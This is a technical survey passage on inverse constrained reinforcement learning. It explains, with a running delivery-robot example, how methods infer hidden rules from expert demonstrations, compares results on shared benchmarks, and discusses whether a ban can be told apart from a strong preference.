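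Choosing the bans that remove the most probability is a case of the maximum coverage problem, which has no known efficient exact solution. But after i bans, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to have removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the most probability that any i bans could remove. That fraction is 100% for one ban, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never drops below 63%. The guarantee applies only to the probability removed, so the bans may not be rules the expert actually follows.

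### A simulated grid and a real floor

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on the 9-by-9 grid. A simulated agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions, with a reward that favours short paths. Some cells produce a "green" or "blue" feature. The true environment includes bans on features, actions and states. The learner gets a version without these bans, along with 100 trajectories sampled from a maximum-entropy expert who obeys the bans.

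The algorithm found a feature ban, then an action ban, then state bans, all of which matched the experiment's known constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for a goal on the right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so, as in the underpass example, its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten runs for each setting. Lowering the threshold produced more false bans, and adding demonstrations produced fewer. More demonstrations help because a permitted cell is less likely to go unvisited by chance. If an unconstrained agent would cross a permitted cell on 10% of trips, there is a 35% chance that none of ten demonstrations crosses it, but only about a 0.003% chance that none of a hundred does. With fewer than ten demonstrations and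 a very low threshold, the predictions could match the demonstrations closely even when many of the bans were false, so a good fit is weak evidence that the learner has found the right rules.

The grid is also an easy test because the simulated expert behaves exactly as the learner assumes. The 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle did not necessarily behave that way. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and let the algorithm ban only squares. It didn't ban every square under the obstacle, because its first bans there made the remaining squares unlikely to be visited, so they fell below the threshold for adding a ban. Lowering the threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle but might have added to the three spurious bans.

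The method also requires demonstrations that never violate the constraint. A single garden crossing in a thousand deliveries reduces the likelihood of the garden ban to zero, so the learner can only infer a less restrictive constraint. Scobee and Sastry left this problem to future work. Later neural-network and Bayesian versions address it and also handle larger environments.

### Shorter paths the expert passed up

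Control engineers came to the same problem by studying machines with known physics, and they call it inverse optimal control. Liu and colleagues write that control methods typically need a known or estimated model of how the machine moves, while ICRL can also learn by trial and error without one. Control engineers usually describe the expert as minimising a quantity, such as path length, which takes the place of the nominal reward.

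The rule that Chou and colleagues proposed in 2018 is stricter than one based on likelihood, since it treats every better path that the expert did not take as a violation. They use hit-and-run sampling for the hard part, which is finding paths that reach the goal, obey all the known limits and are shorter than the expert's. The algorithm treats a whole path as one point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from a path that qualifies, it picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set of qualifying paths, and repeats until its samples cover the set evenly.

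A second program then divides the map into cells and labels each one as allowed or forbidden. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be allowed, and every shorter path must contain at least one forbidden cell. A cell is certain to be forbidden if it is forbidden in every labelling that meets these conditions.

Chou and colleagues use a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area to show how much the shorter paths help narrow down what is forbidden. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. The table gives the number that remain.

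| Demonstrations | Sets left, using demonstrations alone | Sets left, adding shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in only two cells. No task has a shorter path that passes through just one of them, so further demonstrations can't show which one is forbidden, or whether both are.

Long paths are hard to learn from for a similar reason. If an expert avoids a shortcut through a gate, a lawn and a flower bed, at least one of the three must be off limits, but the learner can't tell which. Chou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by changing only a short stretch of the demonstration, or even a single point. If the altered path is shorter, the violation must lie in the part they changed. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) also uses short stretches, and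 extends the sampling to machines whose equations of motion aren't available in closed form.

Chou and colleagues prove that, even with perfect data, the method can identify with certainty only those forbidden states that lie within one step of the boundary, where a step is the furthest the machine can move at once. Any path that goes deeper also crosses this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided the path. This hardly matters for a wheeled robot, which can't reach the middle of a lawn without crossing the edge, but a drone trained on the same records could land there. The expert's objective also limits what the method can learn. When an expert minimising path length travels in a straight line, no shorter path exists, so the method can't infer from that stretch whether the ground on either side is forbidden.

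Scobee and Sastry mainly object that this approach has no principled way to rank the sets that remain. A designer can add a preference, for example for smooth shapes, but has to decide which one. Likelihood provides a ranking, but only by assuming that the exponential formula describes the expert. The strict rule can also fail because a person may overlook a better path. In a driving simulator with human steering, Chou and colleagues treated paths with a cost more than 10% below the driver's as certainly forbidden, and gave paths with smaller savings a lower probability of being forbidden. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments.

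### What holds a path in place

Two years later, the same team relaxed the demand that experts find the best path overall. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, require only that no small change would improve the demonstration. Such a path satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities from optimisation theory. For an objective f and an unknown constraint g(τ) ≤ 0, leaving out the known limits, they include

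∇f(τ) + λ∇g(τ) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λ g(τ) = 0

A string pulled tight around a post behaves the same way. The pull towards a shorter path, ∇f, balances the push of the post, λ∇g, where λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The post pushes only where the string touches it, so a bend in the string shows where the post is and which way its surface faces. Where the constraint doesn't press on the path, λ is zero and g drops out of the first equation. A prohibition that the expert would gain nothing by breaking is therefore nearly as hard to detect with this method as with maximum likelihood.

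The algorithm looks for constraints of a given form, such as boxes, that satisfy the conditions for every demonstration. To classify a point, it searches for one such constraint that allows the point and another that forbids it. If only one search succeeds, the algorithm marks the point as certainly allowed or certainly forbidden. If both succeed, it marks the point as uncertain. The certain classifications are correct provided that the designer chose the right form and the demonstrations are locally optimal, because the true constraint is then one of those that satisfy the conditions, and all of those classify the point the same way.

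Assuming less about the expert also means learning less from each demonstration. In one example, a path detours around a box. If the path is the shortest overall, the learner can mark part of the box as forbidden. If it is only locally shortest, an obstacle as thin as a line would explain the bend equally well, so the learner can't be certain that any area is forbidden. The 2020 method still learned more than sampling in some experiments with complicated dynamics, because sampling finds only a fraction of the shorter paths.

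Uncertainty about the expert's objective can do more damage. Chou and colleagues tried a family of objectives with only two unknown weights but allowed negative values. The expert might then have wanted the longest possible path, which would explain any detour without a constraint, so the method learned nothing. With 20 unknown weights, all positive, the method still fully recovered the constraint. The number of unknowns mattered less than whether any candidate objective could explain the detour by itself.

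Their robot bartender experiment comes closest to inferring a social norm. The algorithm learned from five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a seven-jointed arm serving drinks to a customer. The arm had to avoid the furniture, keep the glass upright and stay out of a zone around the customer, who might find sweeping movements aggressive. The algorithm solved for all 15 unknown measurements in about 17 seconds, including four for the sides of the personal zone. But the researchers had specified in advance that there was a box-shaped zone, so the algorithm learned its dimensions from the demonstrations, not that customers need space.

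Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, search for the constraints that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. Their method handles straight-edged constraints and, like Scobee and Sastry's, adds them one at a time until the improvement becomes small. They also show that if the learner knows how many constraints there are and when the expert is touching each one, two separate points of contact are usually enough to recover an edge exactly in two dimensions.

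In a simulated navigation task with ten demonstrations, Papadimitriou and Li's method identified much more of the permitted area than the 2020 method, and wrongly marked forbidden areas as permitted at a similar rate. The task suited their method because the true constraints were straight edges, while the older method was limited to rectangles around the demonstrated paths. They also chose starting points that would lead the expert to the constraints, and warn that inference can be inaccurate if the expert doesn't reach them.

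### Setting tasks that tempt the expert

If a learner gets information only when the expert's path touches a constraint, it can try to arrange more contact. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents many plausible boundaries at once. Their algorithm finds a point on a plausible boundary where the model is most uncertain, then chooses a start and a goal so that the expert's best path would touch the boundary there. It adds the new demonstration to the data and repeats. In simulations of a unicycle and a quadcopter, and on a real seven-jointed arm, the method recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

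The same approach could reveal the rule about the underpass. The company would send the expert to a customer who is much faster to reach through the underpass than by any other road, and see which way the expert goes. This works only if the expert is still available and the company has some reason to test the underpass.

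## How do the methods cope with continuous, noisy and scarce data?

A delivery robot's position and speed on a real street can take any value, and its sensors may add a hundred more numbers to each state, so its constraints can't be written as a list of banned grid squares. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that gives every combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Most later methods keep a similar network and fix a particular weakness in how it learns.

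### A score in place of a list

Write ζ(s, a) for the score of one step and ζ(τ) for the product of the scores along a trip. One forbidden step is enough to bring the whole product close to 0. In the maximum-entropy formula, this product replaces the all-or-nothing test of whether a trip breaks a constraint:

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z

The learner again looks for whatever makes the demonstrations most likely, but it now gets there in small steps, by adjusting the network's weights θ in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. With N expert trips τᵢ and M trips τ̂ⱼ that the robot makes under the current scores, that direction is approximately

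∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ log ζ(τᵢ) − (1/M) Σⱼ ∇ log ζ(τ̂ⱼ)

The first sum raises the scores of what the expert does, and the second lowers the scores of what the robot does. Where the robot and the expert behave alike, the two sums cancel out.

In the two-route example, suppose the pavement scores 1 and the garden scores g. With β = 1, the robot crosses the garden on 73% of trips when g is 1, 21% when g is 0.1 and 2.6% when g is 0.01. The expert never crosses, so every update lowers g and the robot's crossings fall towards zero.

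Scores can allow for an occasional violation, unlike a list of bans. If the expert crosses the garden once in a thousand deliveries, the garden's score settles at about 0.0004, which is still a ban in practice.

The full training loop has four steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current scores, with an entropy bonus.
2. Record trips that this policy makes.
3. Use those trips and the expert's to update the scores, following the formula above.
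4. Go back to the first step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The first step is to solve a constrained MDP in which a trajectory τ has cost 1 − ζ(τ), where ζ(τ) is the product of the network's scores for each step. Anwar and colleagues want a hard constraint, but they have to set the budget slightly above zero, because the network's output never quite reaches 1 and a budget of zero would rule out every policy. Small shortfalls also compound over a long trajectory. If each of 200 steps scores 0.999, the trajectory scores only 0.82.

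Retraining the policy after every update would be slow, so the algorithm makes several updates with the same recorded trips. It weights each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one, and stops updating when the policy implied by the new scores has drifted too far from the one that made the trips. In tests on a simulated robot, both the weighting and the early stop were important.

To keep the network from forbidding far too much, Anwar and colleagues add a sparsity term to the objective:

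R(θ) = −δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

The sum runs over the expert's trips and the robot's, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The term serves the same purpose as a penalty on the number of bans, but it acts directly only on places that the expert or the robot has visited. If neither ever drives through the underpass, a list of bans permits it by default, whereas the network gives it a score that depends on how the network generalises from the surrounding streets.

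Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a small race track and two simulated robots. On the track, an agent earns 3 points each time it moves onto a marked tile, so without constraints it moves back and forth on one tile instead of driving around the track. The robots were a two-legged "half-cheetah" with an 18-dimensional state and a four-legged "ant" with a 113-dimensional state. Both can move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint prohibited moving more than 3 units back. In all three tasks, the method matched the expert's performance.

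A plain classifier, trained only to tell the expert's trips from an unconstrained robot's, did much worse. One reason such classifiers perform poorly is that the two kinds of trip overlap. The garden route and the pavement route may share most of the road from the depot, so a classifier that treats all of the robot's trips as bad examples will give low scores to stretches of road that are acceptable.

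Peng and Billard's *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) addresses this by treating the expert's states as known to be allowed, and the states on higher-reward trips as an unlabelled mixture of allowed and forbidden ones. It then applies a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for data with no confirmed negative examples, so that the shared road remains allowed.

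### Chance and quotas

The formula for whole trips can make wrong predictions when results are random. Suppose the robot can also take a tram, which makes the delivery worth 12 points if the tram is on time and 6 if it is late, with equal odds. The average is 9, the same as for the pavement, so an expert choosing between the two should take each about half the time. The usual way to extend the formula to random results weights each possible trip by its chance and by the exponential of its reward. This gives the on-time trip most of the weight, so the formula predicts that the expert will take the tram 91% of the time. If the demonstrations use the tram on only half of trips, the learner will lower the tram's score to about 0.1, although there is no rule against trams.

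Maximum causal entropy avoids this error because it assumes the expert chooses actions by their expected value, without knowing how they will turn out. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry used it to infer bans in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021). Baert and colleagues combined it with neural networks in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

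Quotas cause a different problem, because the method of Anwar and colleagues can turn them into near-bans. If the expert has a budget of 0.1 and crosses the garden on 10% of trips, the method gives the garden a score of about 0.04. It then trains the robot with a budget close to zero, so the robot hardly ever crosses.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2023), by Gaurav and colleagues, recovers quotas by alternating between two steps. It trains a policy under the current cost function, then finds a new cost function that maximizes the cost of the policies trained so far while keeping the expert's average cost within a budget. If the expert crosses on 10% of trips and the budget is 0.1, a robot that always crosses leads the method to set the cost at 1 per crossing, the highest value that keeps the expert within the budget. The best policy under that cost also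 crosses on 10% of trips. The designer still has to supply the budget, but in this example a budget of 0.2 would give a cost of 2 per crossing and the same behaviour.

### When there are few demonstrations

Five deliveries and five hundred can lead to the same best estimate of a constraint, but the estimate from five hundred deserves more trust. Bayesian methods represent this difference by giving every candidate constraint a probability. Suppose the company starts by giving a garden ban a probability of 50%. After one pavement trip the probability rises to 79%, and after five it is 99.9%. If gardens are off limits and the company is equally unsure about the muddy underpass, five trips raise the probability of an underpass ban from 50% to only 50.1%, and a thousand trips raise it to 71%. A Bayesian method can therefore show that the underpass ban is still uncertain, whereas a maximum-likelihood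 method has to either ban the underpass or allow it.

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown computed such probabilities in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by drawing many sample constraints. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier Bayesian methods worked only in discrete state spaces or toy environments. Their own method is variational, meaning it replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one that a network can learn. For each state and action, the network outputs two numbers that define a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. A wider curve means more uncertainty about the score.

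Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that Bayesian methods tend to average the distribution into one constraint, with no guarantee that it is strict enough. Their method lets the user set a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. At 90%, it replaces the average score with a pessimistic one that the true score exceeds with 90% probability.

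As a simplified example, suppose the learner starts with no information about whether a type of trip is allowed, and its only evidence is some number of similar trips by the expert, all of them allowed.

| Similar expert trips | Score at 50% confidence | Score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the actual method, a network compares each trip with every demonstration and estimates how much each one counts as evidence. As demonstrations accumulate, the constraint loosens without any loss of confidence. To check whether there are enough demonstrations, the user sets a minimum reward as well as a confidence level. If the policy trained under the constraint earns less than the minimum, the expert has to provide more demonstrations.

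### A common set of tests

Before 2022, most groups tested their methods on their own tasks, usually small grids. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues provides seven shared tasks, five with simulated robots and two with highway driving. Nobody knows exactly which constraints real experts follow, so the researchers wrote their own, trained artificial experts to obey them, and discarded any demonstration that violated them.

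The benchmark reports the violation rate, which is the share of episodes in which the trained policy breaks the true constraint, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the policy collects before its first violation. Both are needed because a robot could avoid every violation by standing still and not doing the task.

The table gives violation rates for four methods. "Plain classifier" separates the expert's behaviour from the robot's without the maximum-entropy model. "Adversarial" adapts generative adversarial imitation learning and adds the logarithm of the score to the reward, so forbidden steps receive a very large penalty.

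| Task | Hidden constraint | Anwar and colleagues | Variational | Plain classifier | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | position ≥ −3 | 40% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Ant | position ≥ −3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | position ≥ −0.015 | 73% | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| Walker | position ≥ −3 | 19% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer | position ≤ 0.5 | 88% | 59% | 84% | 42% |
| Highway, speed | speed ≤ 40 m/s | 31% | 24% | 33% | 14% |
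| Highway, gap | gap ≥ 20 m | 41% | 31% | 33% | 19% |

The variational method violates the constraint in 23% of episodes on average across the seven tasks, compared with 42% for the method of Anwar and colleagues. It also earns the highest feasible reward on four of the tasks. The adversarial method has low violation rates on several tasks, partly because it performs them poorly. On the walker it earns 28 points, compared with 127 for the method of Anwar and colleagues, and on the highway it often drives off the road.

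No method did well on the pendulum task, in which a cart balances a pole and gets more points the further left it goes, up to a point just short of the forbidden zone. The best position is a strip 0.005 units wide. The cart can receive up to 1 point per step for 100 steps, but the best method averaged a total of 6.6 points.

Anwar and colleagues reported expert-level results on the half-cheetah with the same wall at −3, yet in the benchmark their method broke the constraint in 40% of episodes. They counted violations per time step, which gives a lower rate than counting per episode if the robot crosses the wall only briefly. The benchmark's 40% also has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so results on this task vary widely between training runs.

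Subramanian and colleagues later ran their method on the same tasks with random noise added to the robots' movements. At a confidence level of 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot task except the pendulum. On the walker, with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With the confidence held at 80%, the violation rate ended below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward was higher with more demonstrations.

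These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the confidence levels are accurate. A confidence of 70% is the chance that the learned constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate measures the policy's behaviour. If the learned constraint is too lax, the policy can still respect the true one, as long as the reward doesn't encourage the behaviour that the learned constraint wrongly allows. An imperfectly trained policy can also violate a learned constraint that is strict enough.

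### What the simulated robots leave untested

All five robot tasks restrict a single coordinate of the robot's position. They test whether a network can find one threshold among as many as 113 inputs, which is difficult, but the rule itself is simple. It has no exceptions, involves nobody else, and never changes during an episode. A method could pass all five tasks and still be unable to learn how hard a robot may grip a person's arm. Experiments from October 2026 still include the ant and the half-cheetah with their walls at −3.

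Good behaviour on these tasks doesn't show that the learner has found the right constraint either. Liu and colleagues checked this on four small grids, where they could draw the learned constraint next to the true one. Most of the methods produced policies that matched the expert's well, but in most cases they forbade a larger area than the true constraint did, and the sparsity terms made little difference. An overly wide constraint does no harm while the task stays the same, but it becomes a problem when the robot has to cross wrongly forbidden ground to reach a new destination.

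The highway tasks are more varied. They use HighD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, which Liu and colleagues divided into 3,041 scenarios. In each scenario, the learner controls one car while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The human drivers supply only the traffic and the starting conditions. The demonstrations come from an artificial driver that was explicitly given the speed limit or minimum gap during training, so a good score on these tasks doesn't show whether a method can recover a norm that human drivers follow.

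The highway constraints also differ from real norms for practical reasons. Liu and colleagues considered a gap of 60 metres, which matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind the next car, but even an agent that had been given the rule kept leaving the road to keep that distance. They settled on 20 metres, or about two thirds of a second at the average speed in the recordings. They couldn't use a speed limit of 35 m/s because the car starts out faster than that in many scenarios, so they chose 40 m/s (144 km/h). They mention that people leave more room behind trucks and slow down in heavy traffic, but the benchmark uses the same limits in all conditions.

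Imposing both limits at once left violation rates about the same but sharply reduced rewards. The methods also failed to prevent collisions, especially in the task with the minimum gap.

### Experts who break the rule

Real demonstrations contain mistakes. To reproduce this, Liu and colleagues made the simulated experts act at random some of the time, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations violated a constraint. All the methods got worse as that share rose. Anwar and colleagues' method held up best, but it too got much worse at 80%.

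Noise in the robots' movements was less harmful. The methods tolerated small random disturbances, and moderate noise even reduced violations for some methods because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

Bad demonstrations can be useful if someone labels them. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The learner then looks for penalties under which demonstrations from a better group usually have a higher average reward than those from a worse one. Because it only compares recorded demonstrations, it doesn't have to train a new policy for every candidate constraint. This saves a lot of computing compared with the loop of Anwar and colleagues, which retrains its policy in every round.

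An ordinary ranking doesn't show how much worse one demonstration is than another, so the person ranking them also states how large the gaps between groups are. For example, the gap between good and bad might be twice the gap between bad and very bad. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two zones with true penalties of 10 and 100, and the aim was to recover the size of both penalties as well as the fact that the zones were off limits. The method suits norms that differ in importance, such as avoiding pedestrians and avoiding tree branches. However, it needs very bad demonstrations, and producing these by driving at real pedestrians would be too dangerous.

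### Learning without unsafe trips

The training loop of Anwar and colleagues itself poses a safety problem, because the robot drives through the garden during training. The method infers that the garden is off limits by comparing the robot's route with the expert's, which avoids it. Driving through the garden is harmless in a simulator, but many tasks have no good simulator. Anwar and colleagues named learning from logged data alone as a next step.

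*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan et al., 2024) learns constraints from recorded data, so the robot doesn't explore during training. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes the method as using two fixed sets of records, one from the expert and one from other policies that may have broken the constraint. The method looks for patterns of behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's, and treats them as signs of where the unsafe regions are. Something must still have behaved unsafely to produce the second set of records.

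Zhang and colleagues remove this requirement too. Their method, published in October 2026, learns the constraint from the expert's safe records as follows:

1. Train a network to predict how the robot moves, using only the expert's records.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, change the expert's actions slightly at random, and use the network to predict what would have happened.
3. Keep the altered stretches that would have earned more than the original, counting an estimate of the reward still to come afterwards.
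4. Train the constraint network to mark these stretches as forbidden and the demonstrations as allowed. An extra term, adapted from the KKT conditions, favours constraints that would make the expert's choices locally optimal.

The reasoning is the same as in the 2018 paper by Chou, Berenson and Ozay (Glen Chou is an author of both): if an expert passed up a better option, that option was probably forbidden. Zhang and colleagues prove that it was certainly forbidden if the expert's trip is the best one possible and the predictions are exact, but they don't expect either condition to hold fully in practice. Also, a single forbidden step is enough to make an altered stretch forbidden, but the training marks the whole stretch, so some permitted steps are partly treated as forbidden.

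The first test used four simulated mazes and measured overlap, which is the area that both the learned and the true constraint mark as unsafe, divided by the area that either marks. The new method averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for the method of Quan and colleagues. However, the test counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe for every method, so it shows which method puts the constraint in the right place but not which one forbids too much.

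On five simulated robots, the new method reduced the average number of violations by 35% to 97% compared with Quan and colleagues' method. On one version of the ant, violations fell from 88 to 3 per thousand steps, though the reward fell by about a tenth. On another, they fell from 82 to 15 and the reward rose slightly. The new method's constraint learner used 50,000 recorded expert steps, while the older method used those plus 200,000 steps from other policies. This is good evidence that unsafe records aren't always necessary, although it comes from the new method's designers.

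The method's weak point is the movement model, which was trained only on safe driving. Its predictions are least reliable away from the demonstrations, where they matter most for learning constraints. Making only small changes to the expert's actions limits the error but also keeps the search close to the expert's path.

When the designer knows the form of the constraint, far less data may be enough. A simpler version of the method was given one demonstration and the information that the constraint was a wall somewhere along one axis. It placed the half-cheetah's wall at −2.98, almost exactly right, but the ant's at −2.05 instead of −3. Zhang and colleagues link the ant's larger error to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

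### Skipping the constraint altogether

If the company only wants a robot that behaves like the expert, it may not need to learn a constraint. In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to the expert's choices in the recorded states. They measure closeness with the KL divergence and use a Lagrange multiplier to limit how far the policy may depart from the expert, so the learner doesn't have to infer what the expert was avoiding.

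They tested the approach on a simulated marble maze, in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. The ball had to stay above a line and out of a circle. Their policy learned from 40 recorded games and averaged 0.087 violations per game. The method of Anwar and colleagues averaged 1.54, even with eight times as much training, and a policy trained without constraints averaged 1.99.

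Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute the poor result to the expert going around the circle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The older method tended to blend the two routes and send the ball through the middle. Their own method's average rose to 1.71 violations per game in a harder version of the maze with seven circles and two lines.

The test favoured imitation because every game started from a position in the demonstrations, where the expert's choices are a reliable guide. A policy trained by imitation also leaves the company without a rule to inspect, correct or give to a different robot.

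## Can a constraint be told apart from a strong preference?

A company that wants a rule it can inspect also needs to know whether the learner has found the rule the expert follows. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether enough data would single out one explanation. If the expert always takes the pavement, even plentiful data often fit more than one. Different sets of bans predict the same trips, and so does a large enough penalty for crossing the garden. If the learner doesn't know how much the expert values speed, a reward that favours the pavement will also fit, with or without a ban.

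Changing what the expert stands to gain helps distinguish a constraint from a strong preference, but more recordings of the same delivery help surprisingly little.

### Several bans, one set of trips

As in the muddy underpass example, two sets of bans can explain the same trips. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) therefore look for all the cost functions that fit the expert's behavior, which they call the feasible cost set.

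Their main tool is the reward advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the expert expects from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the total the expert expects from taking action a in state s and then following the usual policy. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Where the delivery routes divide, V is 9. The garden route has a Q of 10, so its advantage is 1. The underpass has a Q of 2, so its advantage is −7.

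A cost function is feasible if it makes the expert's policy optimal. Yue, Li and Liu work out what this requires of each action:

- An action the expert takes must have the same expected cost as the expert's average in that state.
- An action the expert never takes, but which would have earned more, must have a higher expected cost than the expert's average.
- An action the expert never takes, and which would have earned no more, gets no extra cost.

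The rule about better actions applies Chou and colleagues' reasoning about whole paths to single actions. It also holds for soft constraints, because an expert with budget left would use it to take the better action. If the expert doesn't take that action, the budget must be used up.

The rule about worse actions is a choice Yue, Li and Liu made when defining their set. A ban on the underpass would leave the expert's policy just as optimal, but the set includes only the cost functions that make as few actions as possible costlier than the expert's own. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) similarly describes ICRL in general as a search for the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the town does forbid the underpass, a learner that prefers as few constraints as possible will miss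 the ban even with unlimited data.

Yue, Li and Liu's experiments illustrate this on four small grids, where a random action replaced the agent's chosen one 5% of the time. Policies trained under the inferred costs came close to the expert's reward and cost on all four. But on two, the overlap between the learned and true constraints levelled off below a perfect match, because some forbidden cells had no effect on what the expert did.

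The set also does not determine the size of the cost. Under a budget of zero, a garden cost of 0.01 has the same effect as a cost of 1,000, so the learner can find out that the garden is off limits, but not whether trespassing is a minor or serious offence.

The rule about actions the expert takes can fail when the constraint is a quota. The robot that crosses on 10% of trips under a budget of 0.1 takes both routes, so the rule would require both to have the same cost, although their true costs are 1 and 0. Yue, Li and Liu therefore assume either a hard constraint or an expert who never randomises.

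### What ten clean trips prove

Even if the learner knows that the garden matters to the expert, it may not know whether the expert treats the garden as forbidden or merely dislikes crossing it. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ICRL with inverse reward correction (IRC), which infers a correction to the known reward instead of a separate constraint, and defines a feasible set for each. If the expert is a perfect optimiser and always takes the pavement, its trips fit both a reward correction with any garden penalty of 1 or more and a hard constraint with any positive garden cost.

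An imperfect expert reveals more, because the size of a penalty affects how often the expert slips. Take a maximum-entropy expert with β = 1, who feels a penalty of k for crossing the garden and would otherwise gain g. The chance of a crossing is

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + exp(k − g))

With a penalty of 5 and a gain of 1, the expert crosses the garden with probability 0.018 on each trip. The probability of ten trips without a crossing is then 0.83, compared with 1 if the garden is forbidden, so ten such trips favour "forbidden" over "a penalty of 5" by only 1.2 to 1.

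Now suppose that crossing would gain 4. The expert with the penalty crosses on 27% of trips and has only a 4% chance of making ten clean trips in a row, so the same record favours a ban by about 23 to 1. In general, N clean trips favour a ban by (1 + exp(g − k))ᴺ to 1. The table gives the number of clean trips needed to reach 20 to 1.

| Penalty the expert might feel | Trips needed if crossing gains 1 | Trips needed if crossing gains 4 |
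|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 166 | 10 |
| 10 | about 24,000 | about 1,200 |
| 50 | about 6 × 10²¹ | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

A penalty of 50 remains possible throughout. To rule it out as convincingly as ten trips rule out a penalty of 5, the company would need a task where crossing gained 49. A single deliberate crossing in the records would show that crossing isn't banned, but records without one can't rule out every possible penalty.

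The strength of the evidence also depends on which alternative the ban is compared with. A penalty of exactly 5 is easy to tell apart from a ban when the gain is 4. But if the learner starts by treating every penalty from 0 to 50 as equally likely, ten clean trips at that gain favour the ban by only about 1.2 to 1, because most of those penalties would also make a clean record likely.

The amount of reward at stake also matters in the theory of feasible costs. Yue, Li and Liu's learner estimates from samples where each action leads and what the expert does, so it can easily mistake a small gain in reward for no gain. Their upper bound on the number of samples depends on the smallest nonzero difference in reward between any action and the expert's behaviour. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the bound.

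### What a strict expert's slips reveal

The calculation assumes that an expert who follows a ban never breaks it, even by accident. This is an odd assumption, because the expert otherwise makes mistakes all the time. A strict expert might steer into the garden on 1.8% of trips through inattention. At a gain of 1, an expert with a penalty of 5 crosses at the same rate.

If the strict expert's slips really are accidents, their rate stays at 1.8% when the gain changes. The other expert crosses on 27% of trips when the gain is 4 and on 95% when it is 8. A violation rate that doesn't rise with the gain is therefore a better sign of a ban than an absence of violations.

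With crossings at two different gains, the learner can also recover the expert's penalty and carefulness together, because the log-odds of crossing form a straight line:

ln( P(cross) / (1 − P(cross)) ) = β(g − k)

The rates of 1.8% and 27% give log-odds of −4 at a gain of 1 and −1 at a gain of 4. The log-odds rise by 1 for each point of gain, so β is 1. They would reach zero at a gain of 5, so the penalty is 5. With records at only one gain, we can't tell a careful expert with a small penalty from a careless one with a large penalty.

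This test is limited in practice because someone has to offer the expert a large gain for breaking the rule. People would break most everyday rules if the gain were large enough. A driver who would never cross a flower bed to save a minute might do so to reach a child who has stopped breathing. If the expert would break a rule only for a gain larger than any the company can test, the company can't distinguish that rule from one the expert would never break.

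### When a finite penalty matches a ban exactly

Whether any finite penalty can reproduce a ban exactly depends on the entropy bonus.

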